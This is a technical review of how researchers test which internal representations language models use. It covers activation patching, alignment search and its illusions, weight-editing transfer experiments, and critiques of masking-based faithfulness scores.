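*How Perturbations Propagate* applied this to GPT-2. It first measured how six kinds of corruption changed the model's output. The table gives the results when each kind affected 30 percent of the text. The first measure is the edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the texts the model generated from clean and corrupted input. The second is the average negative log probability per token, which was 3.92 on clean text.

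| Corruption | Change in generated text | Negative log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters changed the generated text most, while random tokens had the largest effect on the second measure. That measure appears to score the corrupted text itself, so random tokens would raise it even if the model handled them well. The figure rose to 11.03 when the replacement tokens came from a search for the most damaging ones.

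The study then restored each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads in turn and compared the recovery with scores for what that head does. The table gives correlations across heads, with random tokens first and shuffled tokens second. The middle column covers how much more widely a head spread its attention on corrupted text, which can be measured without intervening.

| What the head does | Attention spreads out | Restoring the head helps |
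|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | −0.47, −0.67 | 0.15, −0.01 |
| Attends to earlier copies of a token | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.16, 0.25 |
| Attends to what followed an earlier copy | 0.57, 0.61 | −0.15, −0.02 |
| Promotes the tokens it attends to | 0.13, 0.25 | 0.74, 0.60 |

Attention spread out most in the third row of heads, but restoring those heads helped no more than restoring others, so observation alone would have been misleading. Restoring heads that copy tokens to the output helped much more. The correlation between copying and the benefit of restoring a head remained after the researchers accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights, though it fell to 0.51 for shuffled tokens. They don't conclude that copying itself repairs the damage, because these heads may have more influence on the output in general.

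### Moving activations along a direction

Models often spread information over many numbers instead of storing it in one component. Researchers therefore also test directions, which are weighted combinations of those numbers. To find out how sensitive a model is to a direction, they change an activation *x* to

*x* + *αd*

where *d* is a direction of length 1 and *α* is how far they move along it. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, did this halfway through the model for about two million tokens, with *α* from 0 to 101. Two real activations at that point are typically about 82 apart.

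They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, where *p* is a token's original probability and *q* its new one. The divergence is zero if no probability changes, and about 0.51 if two tokens go from 50 percent each to 90 and 10 percent.

As an activation is pushed further from its original value, the output usually changes little at first, a stretch researchers call a plateau, and then much faster. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations near the start of the model in 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded how far the final layer's activations moved. The steepest change came on average at step 41 when they moved towards another real activation, and at step 52 when they moved towards a random point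 with matching statistics. One explanation for plateaus is that the model suppresses small amounts of noise. If so, a short push along a direction the model relies on may have almost no effect, and a push long enough to change the output may create activations unlike those the model normally produces.

The choice of comparison also matters, as research on sparse autoencoders shows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features and rebuilds the activation from that list, with slight errors. In earlier experiments, Wes Gurnee found that replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving the original the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that the autoencoders were losing something the model needed.

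But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a completely random direction is a poor comparison. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations. Compared with this baseline, the autoencoder errors had an ordinary effect in the layer Lee and Heimersheim studied most closely. The size of the gap varied across layers, and they don't explain why.

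They also found a flaw in an earlier baseline that moved from the original activation towards another one. Moving in this direction partly subtracts the original activation, and that subtraction has a large effect by itself. Without it, directions built from real activations and from random ones with matching statistics had almost the same effect. Giglemiani and colleagues' directions include the subtraction, which may account for some of their gap between steps 41 and 52.

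### Searching for a direction with a predicted effect

Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for directions that play a particular role in a computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies it as a "what-then-where" method, in which the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for its intermediate steps.

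Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extended version to Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights. The prompt told Alpaca to say "yes" only if an item's price lay between two limits. One proposed algorithm first determines whether the price is above the lower limit, then checks the upper one. The search works as follows:

1. Take a base prompt where the price is within the limits, so that the answer is "yes", and a source prompt where the price is below the lower limit.
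2. In the algorithm, replace the base prompt's result for the lower limit with the source prompt's. The algorithm now outputs "no".
3. In Alpaca, replace the part of the base activation that lies along the candidate directions with the same part of the source activation.
4. Adjust the directions, but not Alpaca's weights, to make "no" more likely. Repeat with other pairs of prompts.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same output. At the best place in Alpaca, this algorithm scored 90 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random directions. Two rival algorithms scored 70 and 72 percent, compared with about 60 percent for random directions. Directions learned with one pair of price limits scored 95 percent on another pair. Directions learned on prompts that asked for "yes" or "no" also worked on prompts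 that asked for "True" or "False".

These results are much better evidence than a single successful patch. The algorithm predicts a specific output for every swap, and the directions kept working when the prompts changed. But the search trains the directions to have the predicted effect, and in Alpaca it could adjust 16.8 million numbers to do so.

### An effect through a component that is never active

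Makelov and colleagues object that such a search can create an effect instead of finding one. Suppose a layer has two components. Component 1 carries information but does not affect the output. The output equals component 2, which is always 0 on ordinary inputs. The base input puts the layer in the state (−1, 0), and the source input puts it in the state (1, 0).

To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, we compute

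new state = base + ((source − base)·*v*) *v*

With *v* = (1, 1)/√2, the difference between source and base is (2, 0), and its dot product with *v* is √2. Multiplying *v* by √2 gives (1, 1), so the new state is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

| Patch | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Component 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Component 2 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching either component alone does not change the output, but patching along the diagonal does, because the difference in component 1 pushes component 2 away from 0. The effect is real, but no ordinary input produces it. An alignment search would favour this direction because it is trained to find directions that change the output.

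In a version with three components, the patch even gives the predicted answer. The network turns a number *x* into (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice component 2 plus component 3, so it normally outputs *x* using only component 3. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the state (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching component 3 gives the same output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2. Given a sentence about Mary and John going to a store that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". They searched for a direction that represents which name comes first, both in an MLP that earlier research had found unimportant for this task and in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. They then measured the percentage by which patching the direction reduced the model's preference for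 the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

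Patching a single direction in the MLP had a far greater effect than patching the whole MLP. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation eliminated most of this effect, as we would expect if the patch worked like the two-component example. Each MLP in GPT-2 computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of its independent directions have no effect by themselves.

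### Is this an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the pattern an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information, and they make three main criticisms.

First, the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the three-component network, component 3 is the normal route. Removing the unread part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along what remains changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 percent of the original effect.

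This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues do rescale it, to length 1. This restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even greater. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and 40 percent of it without. Either way, the test fails to identify the normal route in this network, so the criticism is right about this example. GPT-2's MLP passes on 768 numbers instead of one, so the test has a better chance of telling directions apart there.

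Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial in the small network. Rotating its three components turns the misleading direction into the normal route. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. The objection therefore assumes that the model's own division into components is meaningful.

Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing. The other measure, the change in the model's preference for the correct name, can be large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the model still gives the correct name. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in their original paper. They argued that several components often share a task, so three that each shifted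 the preference by this much could together change the answer. This argument is reasonable for small effects in general, but it doesn't help to show that this MLP takes part in the task.

The third criticism concerns a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction will overfit, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on others. This is good practice, but it would not detect the problem in the small networks, because the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the predicted output for every pair of numbers, including pairs not used in the search.

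### Alignments in untrained models

A network with random weights has not learned any algorithm, so an alignment search on it should find nothing. Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the search on an untrained model with the same design as Alpaca. The scores ranged from 0 to 69 percent, while always giving the most common answer would score 66 percent. The search had found directions that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no", and others towards "dog" or "give", rather than the pricing algorithm. The scores fell to zero when the researchers changed the prompts or used a different untrained model.

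Wu and colleagues conclude that the effects arose by chance and that robustness checks can expose them. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, are less favourable, citing CausalGym, a set of language tests whose scoring subtracts a method's success on arbitrary control tasks. After this subtraction, alignment search was on average less selective than methods not trained to produce the effect, including taking the difference between two average activations. Rozner and Shain instead propose fine-tuning a model on one wrong example and following how the error spreads.

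So far, the search has used straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment between network and algorithm can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm then aligns perfectly with any network, provided that

- there are at most as many possible inputs as whole numbers;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
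- every layer has some activation that produces each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the input can be identified from the activations, so the alignment function can compute what the algorithm would output and return an activation that produces the same output. A perfect score is then no evidence of which algorithm the network follows.

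Their experiments suggest this is also a practical problem. They trained flexible alignments on Pythia, a family of language models, for the same kind of task as "Mary and John". The alignments reached 100 percent accuracy even in untrained models, which can't do the task. But the alignments failed when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues say the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting and conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in such studies.

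Restricting the search to linear directions avoids the theorem, and in Pythia the scores of linear alignments followed the model's progress during training more closely. But the restriction is justified only if the model stores the relevant information linearly, and researchers have found exceptions. Rozner and Shain write that linear alignments can find structure in untrained models and miss nonlinear structure in trained ones, and that loosening or tightening the restriction makes one of these problems worse.

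### What would show that a component is in normal use?

To show that a model normally uses part of an activation, an experiment must show that the same part varies with the relevant information on ordinary inputs and affects what later components compute. In the two-component example, component 1 varies with the information but has no effect on later computation, while component 2 has an effect but doesn't vary with the information. Patching along the diagonal combines them, which makes it look as if one direction does both.

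Researchers can check whether a patch leaves the model in a state that occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common methods, including alignment search and sparse autoencoders, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless, for example if later layers ignore the difference, but whether it matters depends on the claim being made about the model.

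A small network that separates class A from class B illustrates the harmful case. Adding the average difference between the classes to either of two B inputs changes the network's answer to A. For one input, the answer changes only through a unit that is inactive on every natural input, while for the other it changes through a unit that some A inputs normally use. A tester who looked only at the answers would count two equal successes, but could tell them apart by recording which units became active.

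Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the patched state back to the nearest point between natural A states. In their example, this removes both the effect of the silent unit and the legitimate effect, because both patched states move to the midpoint between the two A states, which the network doesn't classify as A. A point between natural states can still be unnatural, so losing an effect this way is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

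They also propose adding a penalty to the alignment search for moving away from natural activations. In Alpaca, small penalties made the patched activations more natural while the search kept its accuracy. They note that this reduces the risk of using hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it, and they recommend reporting how far a patch departs from natural activations and testing it in different contexts.

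Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream result comes closest to showing what the model normally uses. Besides searching for a direction that changed the answer, they computed the direction that most strongly shifted the attention of three later heads from one name to the other. Earlier research had found that these heads copy the name into the answer. Patching this second direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 111.5 percent, although they had not trained it to change the answer. This result therefore connects the information to heads that use it on ordinary prompts, which the MLP result does not.

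Ablation on ordinary inputs can add to this evidence, although self-repair can hide the effect of removing a single component. A component that passes these tests on typical prompts may fail them on prompts chosen by a worst-case search.

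## The view that training on one wrong example reveals shared representations

Patching requires a researcher to choose which components or directions to replace, and a flexible enough alignment search can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Rozner and Shain avoid both problems by changing the weights instead of the activations. They train a language model briefly on a single wrong example and measure how far the error spreads to other examples. Their premise is that a representation is whatever carries learning from one case to another. If a model represents ducks as animals in the same way across many sentences, an error learned from one of those sentences should spread to the others, and should spread much less to sentences about roast duck. The researcher doesn't need to know where the model stores this representation or what form it takes.

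### "A glam quacks"

In the example that Rozner and Shain use to explain the method, they take the sentence "A duck quacks" and train the model to put the nonsense word "glam" in place of "duck". The training minimises

*L* = −log [ *p*(*R*ₐ | *C*ₐ) / *p*(*R*ₒ | *C*ₒ) ]

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns, *R* is the word being replaced and *C* is its context, the rest of the sentence. The subscript o marks the original sentence and the subscript a marks the altered one. Both contexts here are "A ___ quacks", *R*ₒ is "duck" and *R*ₐ is "glam". Training lowers the loss by making "glam" more likely and "duck" less likely. In the experiments, training takes between one and five small steps.

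They then test the model on another sentence, such as "The ___ led her ducklings", and compute

transfer = log [ (*p̃*(*R*ₐ | *C*ₐ) / *p*(*R*ₐ | *C*ₐ)) × (*p*(*R*ₒ | *C*ₒ) / *p̃*(*R*ₒ | *C*ₒ)) ]

where *p̃* is the probability after training, and *R* and *C* now refer to the test sentence. We multiply the factor by which "glam" has gained by the factor by which "duck" has lost, and take the logarithm. The table uses made-up probabilities.

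| Test sentence | "duck", before and after | "glam", before and after | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ___ led her ducklings" | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.0001, 0.001 | log(10 × 2) = 3.0 |
| "We ate roast ___" | 0.2, 0.16 | 0.0001, 0.00012 | log(1.2 × 1.25) = 0.4 |

With these numbers, the error spreads mostly to the animal sense. But in the sentence about ducklings, the model still gives "duck" 300 times the probability of "glam", so a high transfer value doesn't mean the model's answer has changed.

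### Why the error spreads

Training on one example affects others because they all depend on the same weights. Suppose a model gives an input *x* the score *f*(*x*), and we change the weights just enough to raise this score by a small amount ε. As Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, show, the score of another input *x′* then changes by about

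ε × (∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x′*)) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖²

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) gives how fast the score of *x* changes as each weight changes. Training on *x* therefore changes the score of *x′* to the extent that the same weights affect both scores in the same direction. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, applied this idea to image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell mammals from vehicles and recorded how much each training step on one image changed the predictions for others. Grouping the images by these changes separated cats from dogs, although the training labels did not distinguish them.

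A simple review classifier shows how such a measure can mislead. Suppose it scores a review by adding up word weights, which are −3 for "awful", +3 for "delicious" and 0 for every other word. We then train it to raise the score of "the soup was awful" by 1. The smallest weight change that does this adds 0.25 to the weight of each of the four words. This raises the score of "the soup was delicious" by 0.75, but that of "an awful film" by only 0.25.

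The two soup reviews get opposite verdicts, and the three words they share have no effect on either. Yet the change spreads between them three times as strongly as between the two reviews that are negative because of "awful". Learning can therefore spread through weights that contribute nothing to the current decision. To rule this out, an experiment needs control sentences that share the words but not the property of interest.

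### Two uses of "-er"

The suffix "-er" can form a comparative, as in "taller", or turn a verb into a noun, as in "teacher". Rozner and Shain collected 98 sentences containing such words. For each sentence, they trained a fresh copy of the original model to drop the suffix, for instance to write "tall" in "The man was taller than the boy", and measured how much this change transferred to all the other sentences. Their main model was RoBERTa-large, a masked language model, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides.

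The summary score is the probability that a random pair of sentences with the same use of "-er" shows more transfer than a random pair with different uses, where 0.5 is chance. RoBERTa-large scored 0.89, and a network of the same design with random weights scored 0.52.

The average transfer values are more informative. RoBERTa splits some of the words into several tokens, so two words may end in the same token.

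| Model | Words end in the same token | Same use of "-er" | Different use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Yes | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Untrained | No | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Trained | Yes | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Trained | No | 1.87 | −0.01 |

In the untrained network, as in the review classifier, the error spreads through a shared token regardless of the token's role in the sentence. In the trained model, the error spreads almost entirely between words that use the suffix in the same way, and no longer spreads from "taller" to "teacher" just because they share a token. This is good evidence that the model learned a distinction that isn't visible in the tokens.

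It is less clear what the distinction is. When Rozner and Shain removed the context and trained on the word alone, the score was 0.995 for words that are a single token, but only 0.681 for words split into several. When they trained the model to produce the unrelated word "blue" in each context, the score was 0.74, so the contexts also help make the distinction. But the model may be grouping the sentences by part of speech rather than by the function of "-er", since comparatives are mostly adjectives and words like "teacher" are nouns. One could test this by training the model to replace "tallest" with "tall" and checking whether that error spreads to "taller".

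### Word senses and cosine similarity

The next experiment used 20 nouns, such as "apple" and "square", each with two to five senses and up to 100 Wikipedia sentences. Rozner and Shain trained each model to replace the noun with "glam" in one sentence and measured transfer to the other sentences.

They compared the results with cosine similarity, which needs no training and measures whether the noun's activations point in the same direction in two sentences. They computed it in the last layer and in whichever layer best separated each noun's senses. The table gives the probability that two sentences with the same sense are more similar than two with different senses.

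| Model | Transfer | Transfer, untrained model | Cosine, last layer | Cosine, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.829 | 0.556 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.811 | 0.502 | 0.759 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.816 | 0.889 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.692 | 0.563 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

Transfer did better than the best layer in three of the five models. In the "-er" experiment, though, the best layer did better than transfer in all five, by 0.001 to 0.171. Its advantage came from words split into several tokens. For single-token words, transfer did better in four of the five models.

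Neither comparison is entirely fair. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores favours cosine similarity, and in the "-er" experiment the cosine method also uses the word itself, while the transfer method replaces it with a blank. The transfer method has an advantage too, because Rozner and Shain chose the learning rate and number of training steps that best separated the labelled classes on a different set of sentences. They call the method unsupervised because its training examples have no labels, but they used labels to choose its settings. They report that many settings worked well.

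Transfer therefore has no clear advantage if the aim is only to sort sentences. It matters more that transfer measures an effect on the output. Two activations can be similar because they contain information that no later layer uses, as with component 1 in Makelov and colleagues' small network. But a high transfer value shows at least that training on one sentence changes what the model predicts in another.

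Some of the detailed results are also persuasive. For "square", the error spread more between the geometric shape and the town square than from either to the company called Square. For "chair", three sentences that didn't fit the pattern turned out to have the wrong labels. But sentences that use a noun in the same sense usually also share a topic, and the error may have spread because of the topic rather than the sense. A researcher could check this by training on "apple" as a fruit and testing whether "glam" also becomes more likely in place of "pear".

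### Sentences with a gap

The last experiment has much better controls. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the person the man liked, and the usual place for an object after "liked" is empty. Linguists call this a filler-gap construction, and they disagree about how much its types have in common. Rozner and Shain used seven types from a dataset that Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald built in 2025 for a study with distributed alignment search.

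The researchers trained Pythia 1.4B, which predicts text from left to right, to continue "I know who the man liked" with "him" instead of a full stop. They then tested it on other types of sentence, for example checking whether it had become more likely to continue "Who the man liked" with "it" instead of "was". The tested pair of words always differed from the trained pair, so the result couldn't come from repeating the trained answer.

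The control sentences had nearly the same words but no gap. In "I know that the man liked", for instance, "him" is a correct continuation. The control matters because some sentence types allow the same next words, and the error could spread between them for that reason alone. Boguraev and colleagues had used a control based on verb agreement ("is" or "are"). That control shares no continuations with some of the gap sentences, so it makes transfer between gap sentences look more specific than it is.

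Transfer from one gap sentence to another was 0.90 higher than transfer to matched sentences without a gap. Compared with the untrained model, transfer rose by 1.55 for sentences with a gap and by 0.65 for those without. So about 40 percent of the increase appears even without a gap, and only the remainder is evidence that the model represents the gap itself.

Rozner and Shain repeated the test on 13 checkpoints, copies of Pythia saved at different points in its training. At the start, the error spread little. By step 512 it spread about equally to sentences with and without a gap, mainly between types that allow the same next words. A difference then began to appear, and by the end of training, at step 143,000, the error spread much more to sentences with a gap. We would expect this if the model first learned which words tend to appear together and only later learned that the gap matters.

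The checkpoints also strengthen the comparison with untrained models. Rozner and Shain chose the size of the training updates to suit trained models, and an untrained network might show no transfer only because such small updates barely change it. But updates of the same size clearly changed the checkpoint from step 512, and that model still didn't distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

They also checked whether training on the wrong example had harmed the model's general performance. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose only from 23.58 to 23.60 on a sample of 10,000 words. This rules out widespread damage, but an average can hide damage to rare cases. If the whole increase came from one token in a thousand, the model's probability for each of those tokens would have fallen by more than half.

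The results differ from those of the alignment search on one point. Boguraev and colleagues found minimal transfer between simple gap sentences and those with an extra clause, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". After subtracting the control, Rozner and Shain found an average transfer of 0.69 between these two groups, compared with 1.12 among simple sentences and 1.36 among those with an extra clause. The alignment search may have missed a shared representation because it looked only for linear ones, or the model may learn about the two groups together but process them differently.

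### Does shared learning mean shared use?

The main objection to the method is that a model may treat two cases alike when it learns without relying on the same representation for both when it runs. The review classifier shows that this can happen, but it is harder to say how often it does in language models.

In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) tested whether networks that represent different relative clauses more similarly are also better at choosing verbs. They trained 75 recurrent networks, an older type of language model, on 20 extra sentences with one grammatical structure and measured how much more likely other sentences became. Training on one type of relative clause, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed", raised the probability of sentences with other types of relative clause more than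 that of sentences with none. If the networks used this similarity to choose verbs, those in which it was stronger should have chosen the correct verb more often in sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims". But the strength of the similarity was not significantly correlated with accuracy on the verb. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the similarity was too weak to help or that the networks don't use it when choosing the verb.

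The result supports the objection less than it seems to, because the networks may not have had such a category. Networks with no previous training showed the same grouping of relative clauses just as strongly. Prasad and colleagues suspect this was because all the contrasting sentences contained "and".

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, make this criticism more generally. They repeated the experiment with a model that only counts sequences of up to four words and therefore can't represent grammatical structure. They also repeated it with the original networks after scrambling the word order of the extra training sentences. In both cases, six of the seven structures showed more transfer within the structure than between structures, although the effects were smaller than in the original experiment. The difference was statistically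 significant for five of those six with the counting model and for all six with the scrambled sentences. Transfer can therefore come from word patterns alone. The matched sentences without a gap largely answer this criticism, but the experiments on "-er" and word senses have no equally close control.

Research on editing facts shows that learning can also spread in ways that conflict with meaning. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes editing models' weights so that they give Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship as Syrian. The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. Editing the original statement changed its negation too because the two had very similar gradients. This doesn't refute Rozner and Shain, because a model that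 gives the same answer with and without "not" does treat the two statements alike. But it means that transfer between two sentences is poor evidence that the model represents how their meanings are related.

Learning also appears to spread between facts that produce similar activations. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the activations for two facts in one middle layer before any edit. They then edited one fact and recorded how much the model's output for the other changed. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlations between similarity and change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

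These correlations are high partly because of the setup. The editing methods generally target the middle layers thought to store facts, so similarity in those layers should matter more than it would if training changed every weight. Baser and colleagues also selected pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise correlations.

A more direct test would use transfer to find a group of sentences, then patch activations between them to see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers have come closest to this test with gap sentences. Alignment search, which intervenes while the model runs, also found structure shared across the different types. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence of shared use than either result alone.

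Even then, transfer doesn't reveal where a representation is. Rozner and Shain say that the method can detect that a model distinguishes two senses of a word, but not how the model encodes them or how to change that encoding to steer its behaviour. Transfer also doesn't identify which words led to a particular decision. If an error spreads from one negative review to another, we learn that the model groups them together, but not whether it classified either one as negative because of "awful".

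Rozner and Shain also acknowledge that the results depend on well-chosen examples and controls, and that they tested only English. Transfer was weaker for words split into several tokens, and they don't know whether this is due to the method or to how models represent such words. The method can't yet use the words after a blank when it tests a model that predicts from left to right, as most current language models do. They therefore can't run their own example, "A ___ quacks", on such a model, because the word that identifies the animal comes after the blank.

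## The objection that these tests measure robustness instead of reliance

Researchers often evaluate an attribution method by masking the words it ranks highest and checking how soon the model's prediction changes. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argue in *Robust Infidelity* that the resulting scores mainly reflect how a model reacts to damaged text. Other researchers call these scores measures of faithfulness, but Crothers and colleagues propose the name "sensitivity to iterative masking".

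### Masking words until the verdict changes

Their version of the score, called fidelity, works as follows:

1. Rank the tokens of a text by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked token with the placeholder for unknown words and run the classifier again.
3. Continue down the ranking until the verdict changes, and record *C*/*N*, where *C* is the number of tokens masked and *N* is the length of the text.
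4. Average over all texts:

fidelity = 1 − average of *C*/*N*

If the verdict changes after 2 of 10 tokens, the text contributes 0.8. If it never changes, the text contributes 0.

The table follows part of a favourable film review through this procedure.

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The ___ images and solemn words | 97.6% |
| The ___ ___ and solemn words | 96.4% |
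| The ___ ___ and ___ words | 71.7% |
| ___ ___ and ___ words | 86.0% |
| ___ ___ ___ ___ words | 94.8% |

The ranking looks sensible, since the probability is lowest once "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" are masked. But the predicted label never changes, so the review adds nothing to the fidelity score, however good the ranking is. Deleting the words instead of masking them doesn't change the label either. This classifier seems to default to "positive" when few informative words remain. If so, masking will often flip the label of negative reviews but rarely that of positive ones, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

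### Why a steady model gets a low score

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT with RoBERTa, a model of very similar design, on four datasets. The table shows results for two of them. F1 measures how well the model classifies ordinary text, with a maximum of 100.

| Texts | Model | F1 | Fidelity | Verdict never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% |
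| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% |
| Wikipedia comments | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% |

The Wikipedia task is to detect toxic comments, and about 91 percent of the comments are harmless. Masking words in a polite comment can't turn it into an insult, so a good classifier's prediction should stay the same. RoBERTa's predictions mostly did, but BERT's changed on 91 percent of the comments, so BERT must have labeled most of the harmless ones toxic once enough of their words were masked.

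We can also work out that, when a verdict did change, RoBERTa had lost about 16 percent of the tokens on average and BERT about 67 percent. If RoBERTa's few changes were mostly on toxic comments, it behaved almost ideally, dropping the verdict "toxic" soon after losing the offensive words and otherwise keeping its verdict. Yet its fidelity is well under half of BERT's. An earlier study found lower scores for RoBERTa and suggested that it might be less interpretable, but Crothers and colleagues think such gaps come from how each model reacts to masking.

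They also point out that masking resembles an attack. When an attack program changed "vote" to "election" in a news story about a recall vote in Venezuela, BERT's label changed from world news to business news. Masking "vote" had the same effect. The topic is the same in all three versions, so a model whose label stayed the same would be better, but it would get a lower fidelity score.

Training on attacked texts affected the scores unpredictably. BERT's fidelity on ordinary film reviews stayed between 45 and 50 whichever of four attacks supplied the training examples. On a second dataset, of online comments, it rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack. BERT is unlikely to have become up to eight times as interpretable on one dataset and no more interpretable on the other.

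These results undermine comparisons between models. They also count against half of premise 3, the inference that a model doesn't rely on a feature if its output is robust to changes in that feature. RoBERTa presumably classifies a polite comment as harmless because the comment contains no insult, and a ranking of the words in the comment can't show that.

### Text unlike the training data

A second part of the objection is that masked text is off-distribution. Crothers and colleagues averaged each text's activations in the second-to-last layer, then averaged the results over each dataset. As they masked more tokens, the dataset average moved steadily away from the average for intact texts, and the masked texts' activations became more alike. For film reviews, which had about 12 tokens each, masking two tokens was enough to visibly separate the altered reviews from the originals on a two-dimensional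 map. On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's activations moved less than BERT's, which is consistent with its more stable predictions.

Crothers and colleagues infer that unfamiliar activations cause the erratic verdicts, but this experiment doesn't test that inference. Activations can change a lot while the answer stays the same, as they did on Labiosa and colleagues' mathematics problems.

Masking is also harsher than the changes found in real inputs. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) tested five language models on altered texts. Realistic edits, such as typing errors and synonyms, had little effect on accuracy or on the attributions, while masking had a drastic effect. Part of the difference must come from lost information, because a reader can recover a mistyped word but not a masked one. The synonym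 edits were also limited, because the program could find synonyms for fewer than a fifth of the words.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that models behave strangely on fragments. The researchers repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model kept its answer, expecting the important words to remain. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", one model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

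On average, 2.3 words remained in questions of this kind and 1.5 in the hypotheses of SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that Wallace and colleagues attacked with trigger words. With so few words, people's score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on entailed sentence pairs fell from 76 to 28 percent.

Feng and colleagues attribute the models' confident answers on fragments to overconfidence, since training never taught the models to be unsure about such inputs. A confident answer to "did" therefore tells us little about how the model handled the full question. But some of the surviving fragments may reveal real reliance. One question asked about the Broncos, and its paragraph said where two American football teams practised. "Broncos" had the least importance for the model's answer, even though it was the only word in the question that identified the team.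 Feng and colleagues think masking a single word correctly exposed a fault in the model.

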